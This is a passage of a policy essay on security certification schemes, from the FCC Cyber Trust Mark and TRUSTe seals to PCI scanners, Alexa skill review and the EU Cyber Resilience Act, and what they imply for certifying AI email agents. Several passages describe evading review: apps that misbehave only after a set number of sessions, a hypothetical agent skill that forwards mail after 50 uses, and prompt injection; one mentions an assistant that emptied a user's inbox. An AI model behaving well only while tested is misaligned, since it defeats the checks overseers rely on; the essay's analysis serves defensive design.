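The FCC's labeling rules, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), exclude third-party components outside the manufacturer's control. They also define a device as something with a radio and a sensor or actuator, so an email assistant sold only as software could not qualify. If the FCC wrote similar rules for agents, the third-party exclusion might remove both the model and the skills from the test.

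The Biden administration announced the program in July 2023, and the FCC adopted its framework in March 2024. A manufacturer would first have an accredited laboratory test the product and then apply to one of several private label administrators for permission to use the mark. One of these, the lead administrator, would recommend the technical standards and test procedures. The FCC selected UL Solutions as lead administrator on December 4, 2024, and conditionally approved a group of administrators a week later.

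UL Solutions delivered its recommendations on technical requirements and label design in June 2025, according to Covington's *FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator* (2026). That month, the FCC paused the program to investigate the company's ties to China. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) identifies the concerns as a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing locations in China. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that an administrator had to be "pretty clean" in this respect. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, thought the agency could easily have dealt with the risk without a pause.

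UL Solutions withdrew as lead administrator on December 19, 2025. In its letter, the company said it had delivered many of the role's "foundational elements" and cited unspecified "other considerations." The FCC (2026) announced ioXt as the new lead administrator on April 13, 2026.

As of late November 2026, no product carried the mark because nobody yet had the authority to grant it. The FCC conditionally approved more administrators in August, but its notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), explains that they may not accept applications until they are accredited for this program. They cannot be accredited until the FCC adopts the standards and test procedures. At the end of October, Wiley still listed the security controls and test methods among the details to be worked out.

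### Political and technical causes of delay

The inquiry into UL Solutions explains only part of the delay. About ten of the 32 months between the FCC's order and November 2026 fell between the pause in June 2025 and the selection of ioXt. The inquiry was a political cause, in that it concerned who should run the program rather than whether a laboratory could test a device such as a baby monitor.

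The remaining time went mostly on ordinary administrative and technical work. The FCC took almost nine months after its order to choose the first lead administrator. UL Solutions then took six months to write its recommendations, and FCC staff were still reviewing them in April 2026, according to the FCC's notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). Staff might have finished that review sooner without the pause, so the two causes are not entirely separate. *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program* (Friedman, 2025) reported that an industry representative in November 2025 expected the FCC to ask for comments on technical requirements "relatively soon". The FCC published a request for comments on October 27, 2026, but it mainly concerned the label, the registry and the program's administration.

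That request includes a disagreement about how often manufacturers should renew a certification, which matters for products that change. Nextgov's *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a committee of stakeholders wanted renewal every five years because a shorter period would burden manufacturers, while FCC staff preferred three years because threats change quickly. At each renewal, the manufacturer would have to meet the current requirements, including any added since the last certification. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks after sale for baby monitors, home cameras and products for children. An AI agent with weekly releases would go through about 150 versions between three-year renewals.

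Another reason for manufacturers to hesitate is that the FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits. If a labeled camera leads to a break-in, its manufacturer may face a claim over what it said about the camera's security. That may discourage some careful companies from applying, but it also makes a false declaration riskier.

Public comments are due on December 23, 2026. Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who took charge of the rollout in October, hopes that shoppers will see labeled products within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). To meet that goal, the FCC has to adopt the standards, and the administrators have to gain accreditation, which they have up to six months to do. Manufacturers then have to get their products tested. A first label in late 2027 would come more than three and a half years after the order.

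### Whether labels change what people buy

Manufacturers will pay for a voluntary label only if it helps them sell products. Burkard told Collins that Americans were willing to pay more for stronger protection, but the interview supports this with a link to a product-review site, which is weaker evidence than experiments offer.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) had people choose between devices that differed in price, functions and label. Participants were more likely to pick a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for better functions. These purchases were hypothetical, and people may pay less when they have to spend their own money.

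In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by giving 180 participants a financial reason to answer truthfully. The participants still offered significantly more for devices with better practices. The improvement they valued least was a second login step in addition to a password, mainly because it was inconvenient. Buyers of an email assistant might similarly dislike a version that asks for approval before every deletion, even if it earned a better label. Participants in both experiments were also paying attention when they saw the label, unlike shoppers at a crowded shelf.

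Whether labeled devices are more secure is a separate question. The CSA official said Singapore tracks the number of labeled products, any movement toward higher levels, public awareness and the number of infected devices in the country. Singapore identified about 2,700 infected devices in 2024 after an operation against a global botnet, a network of devices under an attacker's control. The official hopes this number will fall as labeled products spread.

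A fall in infections would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because police might have shut down a botnet or people might have replaced old routers for other reasons. CSA could learn more by comparing infection rates for labeled and unlabeled devices of the same type and age. It could also buy labeled devices in shops and check them against their makers' declarations. CSA can ask a manufacturer to fix a product that falls short, or review or remove its label, but only if somebody discovers the problem.

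### The UK's mandatory minimum

When Singapore launched its label in 2020, the UK was already moving toward compulsory rules based on the same European standard, as IoT Australia's *Singapore launches security labelling for consumer IoT devices* (2020) noted. Those rules, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, took effect on April 29, 2024. Manufacturers of connected consumer products may not use universal default passwords. They must publish a way to report security problems and state the minimum time they will provide security updates.

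The UK's requirements are close to Singapore's level 1. As in Singapore, the manufacturer declares its own compliance, in a statement that accompanies the product, and no laboratory has to review it. A manufacturer can sell a camera in Singapore without the label, but a manufacturer that ignores the UK's rules faces a fine of up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Union is also imposing duties on makers of connected products, starting with reporting duties that took effect in September 2026.

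A mandatory minimum can remove the worst products from the market even if shoppers ignore labels and nobody will pay extra for security, but it gives manufacturers no reason to do more. The UK's rules also do not set how long support must last, so a company can comply by disclosing that it will provide updates for only a short time. A voluntary label with several levels can reward better products if buyers care. Singapore's policy for routers combines the two, with a compulsory lower level and optional higher ones.

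The UK's approach could work for a few agent failures that a regulator can describe exactly. For instance, the regulator could require email assistants to keep permanent deletion off until the user turns it on. A company selling one would have to comply or risk a fine. Fines would have less effect on open-source agents, because the volunteers who write them may have no revenue and no office in the UK.

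## Whether certifiers catch violations: card terminals, web seals, voice apps and factory audits

A shopper who trusts a label, or an agency that buys from a list of certified products, assumes the certifier would have rejected a bad product. Few schemes publish figures that would let a buyer check this. Researchers have therefore attacked certified products, or submitted deliberately bad ones to see whether the certifier would reject them.

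### Who pays the tester and who bears the loss

The NSA had good reason to fail weak products under the Orange Book, because it was protecting its own government's secrets. A laboratory that the vendor picks and pays has less reason to be strict. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) predicts that vendors will look for a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Laboratories with high standards have complained of losing business.

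Anderson and Fuloria (2009), in *Certification and Evaluation*, compare this to British school exams, which competing companies sell. Schools tend to choose the exams they think are easiest for their pupils, and by 2007 even the head of one exam company admitted that declining standards were a problem. The designers of Common Criteria foresaw that laboratories might likewise compete by lowering their standards, so they made laboratories depend on a government license. But Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its license, however many flaws were later found in products it had evaluated, and Murdoch and his coauthors still knew of none three years later.

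Governments have their own reasons to avoid revoking a testing laboratory's license. In the late 1990s, France proposed a design for digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, that Britain and Germany considered insecure. The French had an English laboratory evaluate a Protection Profile that suited French industry. Britain could then object only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, and it let the French design through.

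A lenient evaluation does the most damage when the people who rely on it have no say in it. Anderson and Fuloria contrast bank customers, who may have to pay for fraud on a system they did not choose, with the owners of industrial plants. Plant owners lose money if a saboteur stops production, and they employ engineers who understand the equipment, so they have a reason to demand a rigorous evaluation and the ability to do so. Anderson and Fuloria think these owners should drive certification in their industry.

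A large company that gives its staff an email assistant is in a similar position to the plant owner. A private user is closer to the bank customer, and so are the people who email that user, whose messages the assistant might leak even though they never agreed to its use.

### The terminal and the paperclip

Bank customers in Britain type their PINs into shop terminals called PIN entry devices. A thief who records the PIN and the card's details can make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, examined two of the most widely used terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. Visa had approved both. A terminal could qualify in several ways, for example if defeating its tamper detection would cost an attacker more than $25,000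 per device.

The Ingenico had a mesh of sensors to detect drilling, but it also had a compartment at the back that anyone could open, with small holes in the circuit board behind it. The researchers put a bent paperclip through one of these holes and hooked it onto the line that carried the unencrypted PIN between the card and the terminal. To attack the Dione, they drilled a small hole and used a needle. Equipment to record the data cost a couple of hundred pounds, according to the researchers' web page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC and captured a journalist's PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

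The Ingenico terminal had also passed what its promoters called a Common Criteria evaluation. When the researchers asked for the report, APACS, the British banks' trade association, refused to release it or name the laboratory. GCHQ, the agency that issues Common Criteria certificates in Britain, said the terminal had never been through official certification. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it privately for APACS, and GCHQ did not object to the phrase "Common Criteria Evaluated" as long as nobody wrote "Certified". The failure is therefore stronger evidence against Visa's and APACS's approvals than against Common Criteria. But few shopkeepers would have known the difference between "Evaluated" and "Certified", and GCHQ did little to protect the Common Criteria name.

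APACS left the terminals in service, replying that the attack was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. Its argument has some merit, since a demonstration by experts does not show how often thieves will use an attack. However, Irish criminals were already planting Bluetooth bugs in supermarket terminals in 2008. Banks often told customers who reported fraud that they must have been careless with their PINs. Murdoch and colleagues say that banks also cited certification in court while withholding the reports that might have revealed its limits.

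Drimer and colleagues suspected that no cheap terminal could meet the requirements, because a criminal might be able to slip a thin circuit board into the card slot. If so, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal, and no vendor would have paid it to do so. A laboratory asked to confirm that an email assistant resists all prompt injection would face the same pressure to pass products that do not qualify. The laboratory could more easily fail a product on a requirement that other products already meet.

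### Which vendors seek a certificate

A weak test also affects who applies. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what sites said about themselves. Dishonest sites could get the seal about as easily as honest ones and needed it more, which led to what economists call adverse selection.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the TRUSTe seal among roughly half a million of the most popular sites. To measure how the sites behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software signed up at each site with a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4 percent) failed these tests, compared with 13,148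 (2.5 percent) of the 528,457 sites without it.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should raise a visitor's trust. The condition is

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that good sites must hold the seal more often than bad ones do. In his data, about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who noticed the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and also when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

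Many of the 50 sites may not have broken TRUSTe's rules, which did not restrict the software a site offered or how much email it sent. So the comparison is better evidence about who bought the seal than about whether TRUSTe overlooked violations. TRUSTe's enforcement record is more direct evidence of whether it did. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two seals in ten years.

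The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He had no test results from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites behaved then as they did later. His explanation is that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could then exploit until the public noticed. A scheme for agents that began by certifying a few famous companies could decline in the same way.

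A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites failed. This is encouraging, but the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant because the sample was too small. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

A certificate attracts the better vendors only if it costs them less than it costs the others. For agents, testing behavior would probably achieve this better than reviewing documents. The maker of an assistant that already asks before deleting mail could pass immediately, while a competitor whose assistant doesn't ask would first have to fix it.

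### How deep the tests go

The payment card industry requires online shops that take cards to pass a security scan every quarter. The scanner, a commercial service, probes the shop's website over the internet and certifies it if it finds nothing serious. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a shop with 35 deliberate flaws. Scanners could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could be certified.

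The researchers ordered scans from six services. After the first scan, they fixed only what the service required, then requested rescans until the service certified the shop. They could not name the services because some forbid customers to publish test results.

| Scanner | Approved by the card industry | Price | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
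| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanners 1 and 4 used the same scanning system at very different prices, and the $250 service left fewer flaws in place than either. All six scanners certified a shop that still sent login details over an unencrypted connection.

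Some of these failures were technical. None of the services found either of the two login forms that let an attacker type commands to the database. The researchers also tried four general web scanners, and only one found either form. Other failures look more like leniency. Every service noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the industry's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Rahaman and his coauthors suggest this is because a strict scanner may lose customers who get tired of failing.

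They also ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that accepted cards, and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. That figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common flaw, found on 63 percent of the sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit. The researchers also assumed, without confirming it, that most of the sites had passed their scans. Still, 14 percent sent sensitive information unencrypted, the same flaw that all six services had missed.

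The card industry's council tests scanning companies before approving them and keeps changing the test so that they cannot learn it. It also told Rahaman and colleagues that it warns or removes companies when customers send bad feedback. Common Criteria laboratories seem to have faced less discipline than this, but customer feedback is a weak check because a shop has little reason to complain about a company that lets it pass. A scheme for agents could check its laboratories by posing as an ordinary vendor and sending them an email assistant with known faults, perhaps including one that appears only in a very large inbox.

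Amazon and Google themselves certified voice apps, the third-party add-ons for Alexa and Google Assistant, so vendors did not choose the tester. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted apps that each broke one of 55 content and privacy policies, for instance by advertising to children or asking for their names. Amazon certified all 234 apps it received. Google certified 148 of 381 (39 percent), including 24 percent of the apps for children and 52 percent of the rest.

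Amazon had rejected 41 of the apps. The researchers then added a counter so that the offending reply came only after, for example, the fifth session. Of the 41 apps, 38 passed on the next attempt and the other three passed later. Amazon's reviewers usually tried fewer than three replies. Amazon also did not always act on the violations it saw. A person or automated tool at Amazon gave a full name to a children's app whose developer had declared that it collected no personal information, and Amazon still approved the app. Amazon rejected another app twice for hate speech, giving different reasons, and then certified it with the same content.

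Google's results show that a platform can do considerably better than Amazon did, though stricter review may mean fewer apps. Google's store had only 114 apps for children, compared with Amazon's 3,401, and Cheng and colleagues think its stricter review may partly explain the difference. The researchers kept resubmitting their apps until they succeeded, so their results don't show that Amazon's store was full of dangerous apps. They also tested 755 of Amazon's existing children's apps, chosen because they seemed more likely to have problems, and found violations in 31. Amazon said afterward that it had added further checks.

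So preventing vendors from choosing their testers is not enough if the tests are shallow. The same use counter would work just as well in an agent's skill. A newsletter skill could behave properly for its first 50 uses and then begin forwarding mail, and a laboratory that tried it ten times would find nothing wrong.

### Changes after approval

Most of what a voice app did depended on code on the developer's server. Neither Amazon nor Google asked for a new review when that code changed. Cheng and his coauthors got Amazon to certify a children's app that asked only for a first name. They then changed the question on their server, and the certified app asked for a full name and stored the answer. They deleted their test data and confirmed that no real users had been affected.

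A more thorough first test could not have prevented this, because the violation did not yet exist. Reviewers could not read the code, so they had few options besides talking to the app. *SkillDetective*, a later project that automated the testing of published apps, also had to rely on conversations with them. Repeating such conversations after approval would give a platform some chance of noticing a change.

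A dishonest developer could also publish a harmless app, collect good reviews and change the app once it had an audience. The reviews would help it find that audience, because Cheng and his coauthors found that when several Alexa apps had the same name, Alexa opened the one with the most reviews. Yet in a survey of 203 people, 71 percent of Alexa users and 90 percent of Google users said that they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content.

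Agent skills closely resemble voice apps, but if a skill consists of files that the user installs, a reviewer can read all of it, and the harness can refuse to load any version whose checksum differs from the certified one. This protection fails if the skill tells the agent to fetch instructions from a website, because the skill's author can rewrite those at any time. A certifier could prohibit such skills, but this would exclude many useful ones. Skills can also do more harm than the voice apps in these experiments, which could mostly just talk and listen, because a skill in an email assistant can use whatever tools the assistant has.

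### Changing how auditors are assigned and paid

The Indian state of Gujarat has had a scheme for outside audits of polluting factories since 1997. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants (a back-check). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

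Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their emissions, presumably because an honest report could lead to a penalty.

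This is the best evidence that a scheme can fix its auditors' incentives, because random assignment rules out the possibility that cleaner plants ended up with stricter auditors. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the main result does not show how much each change would achieve alone. A scheme that paid laboratories centrally but never repeated their tests might get much less of the benefit.

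A certification scheme for agents could copy all of these measures. Vendors would pay a standard fee to the scheme, which would pick a laboratory at random and have a second one repeat some of the tests. Back-checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney. The second laboratory would need the exact version that the first had tested, including the model, and would have to run each test many times because an agent may act differently on the same request. Random assignment also requires several competent laboratories, which a new field may not have. A central pool would help an open-source project only if other people paid into it.

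Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India (2025). National rules that followed in August 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Mongabay India points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest, and Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Regulators can also have conflicts of interest. Permits are the largest source of revenue for several of India's pollution boards, according to Mongabay India, and a certification body that depends on application fees would have a similar reason to avoid driving applicants away.

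Another approach is to have the certifier pay for its mistakes, as the insurers behind the early UL did. *Assurance and Sustainability* reports that some insurers' testing laboratories, for example in Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved. American ones seem more reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. A certifier of agents that also arranges insurance could have a similar reason to be careful if it loses money when a certified agent fails.

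Drimer and colleagues proposed rewards for finding vulnerabilities in certified equipment that the public has to rely on. Anyone who found one and disclosed it responsibly would receive $10,000 if the product had been evaluated at Common Criteria level 3, and $100,000 at level 4. The body that licenses the laboratories would pay the rewards, giving it a financial reason to discipline careless laboratories. Rewards of this size would quickly bankrupt a certifier that promised an email assistant could resist all prompt injection. The certifier could more safely offer them for a narrow claim about what the harness blocks.

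## Certifying the maker's process: the EU Cyber Resilience Act and FedRAMP 20x

Amazon and Google approved voice apps that developers could then rewrite on their own servers. A certifier can address the risk of later changes by examining how the maker builds, patches and reports on its products, since a maker with good habits is more likely to release good updates. Or it can continuously collect evidence from the running product to detect bad changes soon after they happen. Patel did not think certifying the maker's process was ready to replace Common Criteria, which examines one fixed version of a product. The EU Cyber Resilience Act nevertheless makes a similar process-based approach compulsory for most software and connected devices sold in Europe. FedRAMP 20x, a US program for cloud services, relies more on continuous evidence.

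### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to commercial products that can connect to a device or network, except some that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. Most of its duties begin on December 11, 2027. Cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII* lists the requirements in two parts, the first covering security properties that the product must have and the second covering processes that the maker must run to handle vulnerabilities.

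A company that sells an email assistant for users to install would start with a risk assessment. The assessment might list injected emails, stolen mailbox passwords and malicious skills, and record what the company has done about each. The company cannot accept a risk just because a remedy would be expensive, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance. If no available measure is good enough, the company may have to change the product's design or purpose. No vendor can rule out prompt injection, so the company might, for example, have to stop the assistant from sending mail without approval.

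The assistant must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. The company must then keep a list of the assistant's software components, test it regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and deliver the updates securely. It must do so for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner. The UK's rules for connected devices only require a maker to disclose how long support will last.

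Reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix. These duties also apply to products that went on sale before December 2027, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. The EU's reporting website opened on the day the duties began, but it does not yet record when the maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A regulator enforcing the 24-hour limit would therefore depend largely on the maker's own records.

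The reports will also miss many failures of trustworthiness. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has exploited it, and nobody attacked Summer Yue's assistant when it emptied her inbox. The maker of such an assistant must also report severe security incidents, but it could argue that an agent misreading its user is not one.

### Who checks the maker

The European Union's *Article 32 Conformity assessment procedures for products with digital elements* (2024) requires the maker to assess both the product and its own processes. For most products, the maker can do this without an outside body, declare conformity itself and apply the CE mark, but it must keep documents that regulators can demand.

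The Act is stricter with "important" products, such as smart door locks and baby monitors. Makers of some of these can still assess themselves if they follow a harmonized standard, a European standard that the EU has formally accepted as a way to show compliance. As of July 27, 2026, the EU had not accepted any for this Act. All other makers of important products need an outside assessment. One option is full quality assurance, in which an outside body approves the maker's system for designing and testing products instead of examining each version. This is the closest the Act comes to certifying a process, and it would probably suit software with weekly releases better than a laboratory evaluation would.

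The Act classes a product as important based only on its core function. An email assistant that stores passwords is still mainly an email assistant, so it would probably not fall into the category for password managers, and its maker could assess the product itself. European shoppers may therefore see the CE mark on many agents that no outsider has tested. The mark would still be more credible than a TRUSTe seal, because regulators can investigate and fine a maker that breaks the rules. But they have to suspect a problem first, and the Act covers so many products that they can inspect only a small share.

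### Which updates need a new assessment

Routine updates cause less trouble under the Cyber Resilience Act than under Common Criteria. The maker must repeat its assessment only after a "substantial modification," a change that affects the product's compliance or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives several examples.

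| Update | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a flaw that let people bypass the login | No | It only reduces risk |
| Group chat in a messaging app | No | The maker had assessed this feature before the first release |
| A "remember me" option that stores login tokens | Yes | Thieves could steal the tokens, a risk the maker had not assessed |
| Automatic decisions about which emails or messages to show or suppress | Yes | The app used to organize content and now makes decisions for the user |

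These rules remove most of the conflict between patching and staying certified. A maker can fix a security flaw the same day without losing the CE mark, and even after a substantial modification it does not have to repeat tests on unchanged parts. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), by the industry group Cybersecurity Coalition, adds that minor updates do not automatically restart the five-year support period.

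They also give the maker a reason to write a very broad first assessment. If the email assistant's maker had already assessed payments, calendar access and outside skills, it could add all of them later without starting again. That would be reasonable if it had worked out safeguards for each. But the maker could also describe future features vaguely, and it usually decides for itself whether a new feature matches the description.

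A new model is harder to classify. The assistant's purpose would stay the same, and the maker could have planned from the start to change models regularly. But if the new model treats "tidy up" as permission to delete, the user faces more risk. The maker could discover this only by testing the new model's behavior, so it would have to do much of a new assessment to learn whether it needs one.

Memory does not fit these rules well either. An assistant that starts ignoring a sender because of a stored note has changed its behavior without an update from the maker.

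### Volunteers, stewards and sellers

An individual who publishes an email assistant's code for free has no duties under the Act, even if the project's page has a donation link. Someone who makes money from the software has the duties of a manufacturer. That includes anyone who charges for it, and may include anyone who uses a free product to sell other services or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes beyond improving security or compatibility.

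The open-source software steward falls between the volunteer and the manufacturer. A steward is an organization, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software that others will use commercially. Stewards need a documented policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with regulators. Because their duties are lighter than a manufacturer's, they may not put the CE mark on the software. A company that offers free and paid versions of the same program is a steward for the free version and a manufacturer for the paid one. The Cybersecurity Coalition complained that the final guidance leaves unclear whether a company that gives a project only incidental help could also become a steward.

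A company that builds a commercial product on open-source code is responsible for the whole product. It has to check the components it uses, for example by looking at their update history, searching databases for known vulnerabilities or running more tests. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainers and, where appropriate, share its fix. An open-source agent could benefit from this if several companies sold products based on it, much as OpenSSL benefited from companies that needed validation. A user who downloads the free version would also benefit from the shared fixes, but no manufacturer would be responsible for that copy.

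If ten companies use the same component, each has to check it. The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) allows the Commission to create voluntary programs to avoid some of this repetition. Developers, users or other parties could assess open-source software against some or all of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and companies could then rely on the result in their own checks. According to the Act's introduction, other parties, including manufacturers and public bodies, should also be able to start or pay for an assessment, as OpenSSL's sponsors did.

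The Commission does not appear to have created such a program yet. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM in early 2026 listed a study of voluntary attestations among the work still to come. In April, a group of open-source organizations supported the idea in a joint statement (Giacomoni, 2026, *ORC's Joint Statement*). They hoped a program would reduce the compliance burden and bring projects long-term funding.

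Writing for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed group, Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that some proposals for self-attestation could upset the balance that Article 25 was meant to strike. If customers came to expect an attestation from every project, maintainers might end up doing unpaid work that the Act assigns to manufacturers. Having the companies that use the code pay for an outside assessment would avoid this.

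### Does AI make any assessment out of date?

The Cyber Resilience Act is more flexible than Common Criteria, but *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that the Act still depends on assumptions that AI has overturned. The paper concerns AI agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities in other products, such as cameras and robots, and does not address whether the agents themselves are secure.

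According to Mayoral-Vilches, the Act's drafters assumed that finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill. AI agents can find far more of them, but Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can still work, because makers can concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and document their reasons.

Three of the Act's other assumptions cause more trouble. The first is that a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale. Suppose a camera goes on sale with no known exploitable flaws, and a week later an AI agent finds one for about $100. An attacker can now break into the camera, but no rule requires a new assessment because the camera has not changed. The Act also assumes that makers can usually issue a fix before attackers strike, and that attacks are rare enough for each report to be informative.

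Mayoral-Vilches supports the point about fixes with 3,549 cases from the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset that pairs each vulnerability with its first known exploit. The median time from disclosure to exploit was 771 days in 2018, 68 in 2021, 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. Over the same period, the share of these vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19 to 54 percent. In the EU's vulnerability database, the median fell similarly, from 202 days for vulnerabilities published in 2021 to 5 days for those published in 2023. This is weak confirmation, because 99.8 percent of the exploited vulnerabilities in the EU data also appear in the equivalent US catalog.

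Most of the decline happened before capable AI agents existed, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, so those agents cannot have caused most of it. The median is zero partly because of rounding to whole days. The dataset includes only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which are fewer than 1 percent of all published ones. A maker can conclude that it has little time to fix a flaw that attackers want to use, but not that attackers will use most flaws.

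Evidence from later in 2026 supports the claim that AI finds many more vulnerabilities. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's security research group, reports that Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Dontje attributes the rise to AI models working through decades of old code. Open-source projects are "getting flooded" with reports, so volunteers are less likely to be able to fix everything promptly.

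The number of published vulnerabilities rose by 105 percent in a year, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 37 percent. By late October, Dontje knew of attacks using only 3 of the 975 flaws from September. More may have followed, and some attacks go unnoticed, but exploitation is still far from constant enough to make reports uninformative. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, calls the record number of fixes a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

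Mayoral-Vilches also doubts that makers can tell which flaws to fix first. Of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a day, 42 percent scored below 10 percent on EPSS, a widely used estimate of the probability of exploitation. But the other 58 percent scored 10 percent or more, which is high given how few vulnerabilities attackers exploit overall. The scores date from July 2026, and some may have gone up after the attacks, so they are not a fair test of how well EPSS predicts exploitation.

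The Act requires the maker to keep testing throughout the support period, so the claim that it relies on a one-time assessment is only half right. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's final guidance, the maker must also review whether new threats require new tests, rather than just repeat the old ones. A maker that follows this guidance would respond to better attack tools even if its product had not changed. But Mayoral-Vilches is right that the CE mark stays the same as the maker does this, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether the maker last ran a useful test a week ago or two years ago.

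Mayoral-Vilches proposes that a certificate should show that an AI defender is continuously testing and protecting the product. In controlled trials, a defender cut the share of goals that an attacking agent achieved from 79 to 14 percent on a humanoid robot, and from 75 to 8 percent on a robotic lawn mower. The defender was part of a product from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, which also builds attacking agents. If regulators adopted the proposal, makers would have to buy or build such defenders. The results may be right, but given this conflict of interest, other researchers should repeat the trials before a regulator relies on them. Mayoral-Vilches also concedes that an AI defender gives attackers one more thing to attack.

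*The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026), also from Cisco's research group, proposes continuous testing by independent evaluators, which would avoid some of this conflict. Liles adds that researchers still need to establish which methods work and how much they cost to sustain.

### Agents under two EU laws

Whether an email assistant falls under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on where it runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app the user downloads and installs is a product under the Act, but software on a remote server that the user only visits is not. Two assistants with the same model and features could therefore have different legal duties if one is installed and the other runs in a browser.

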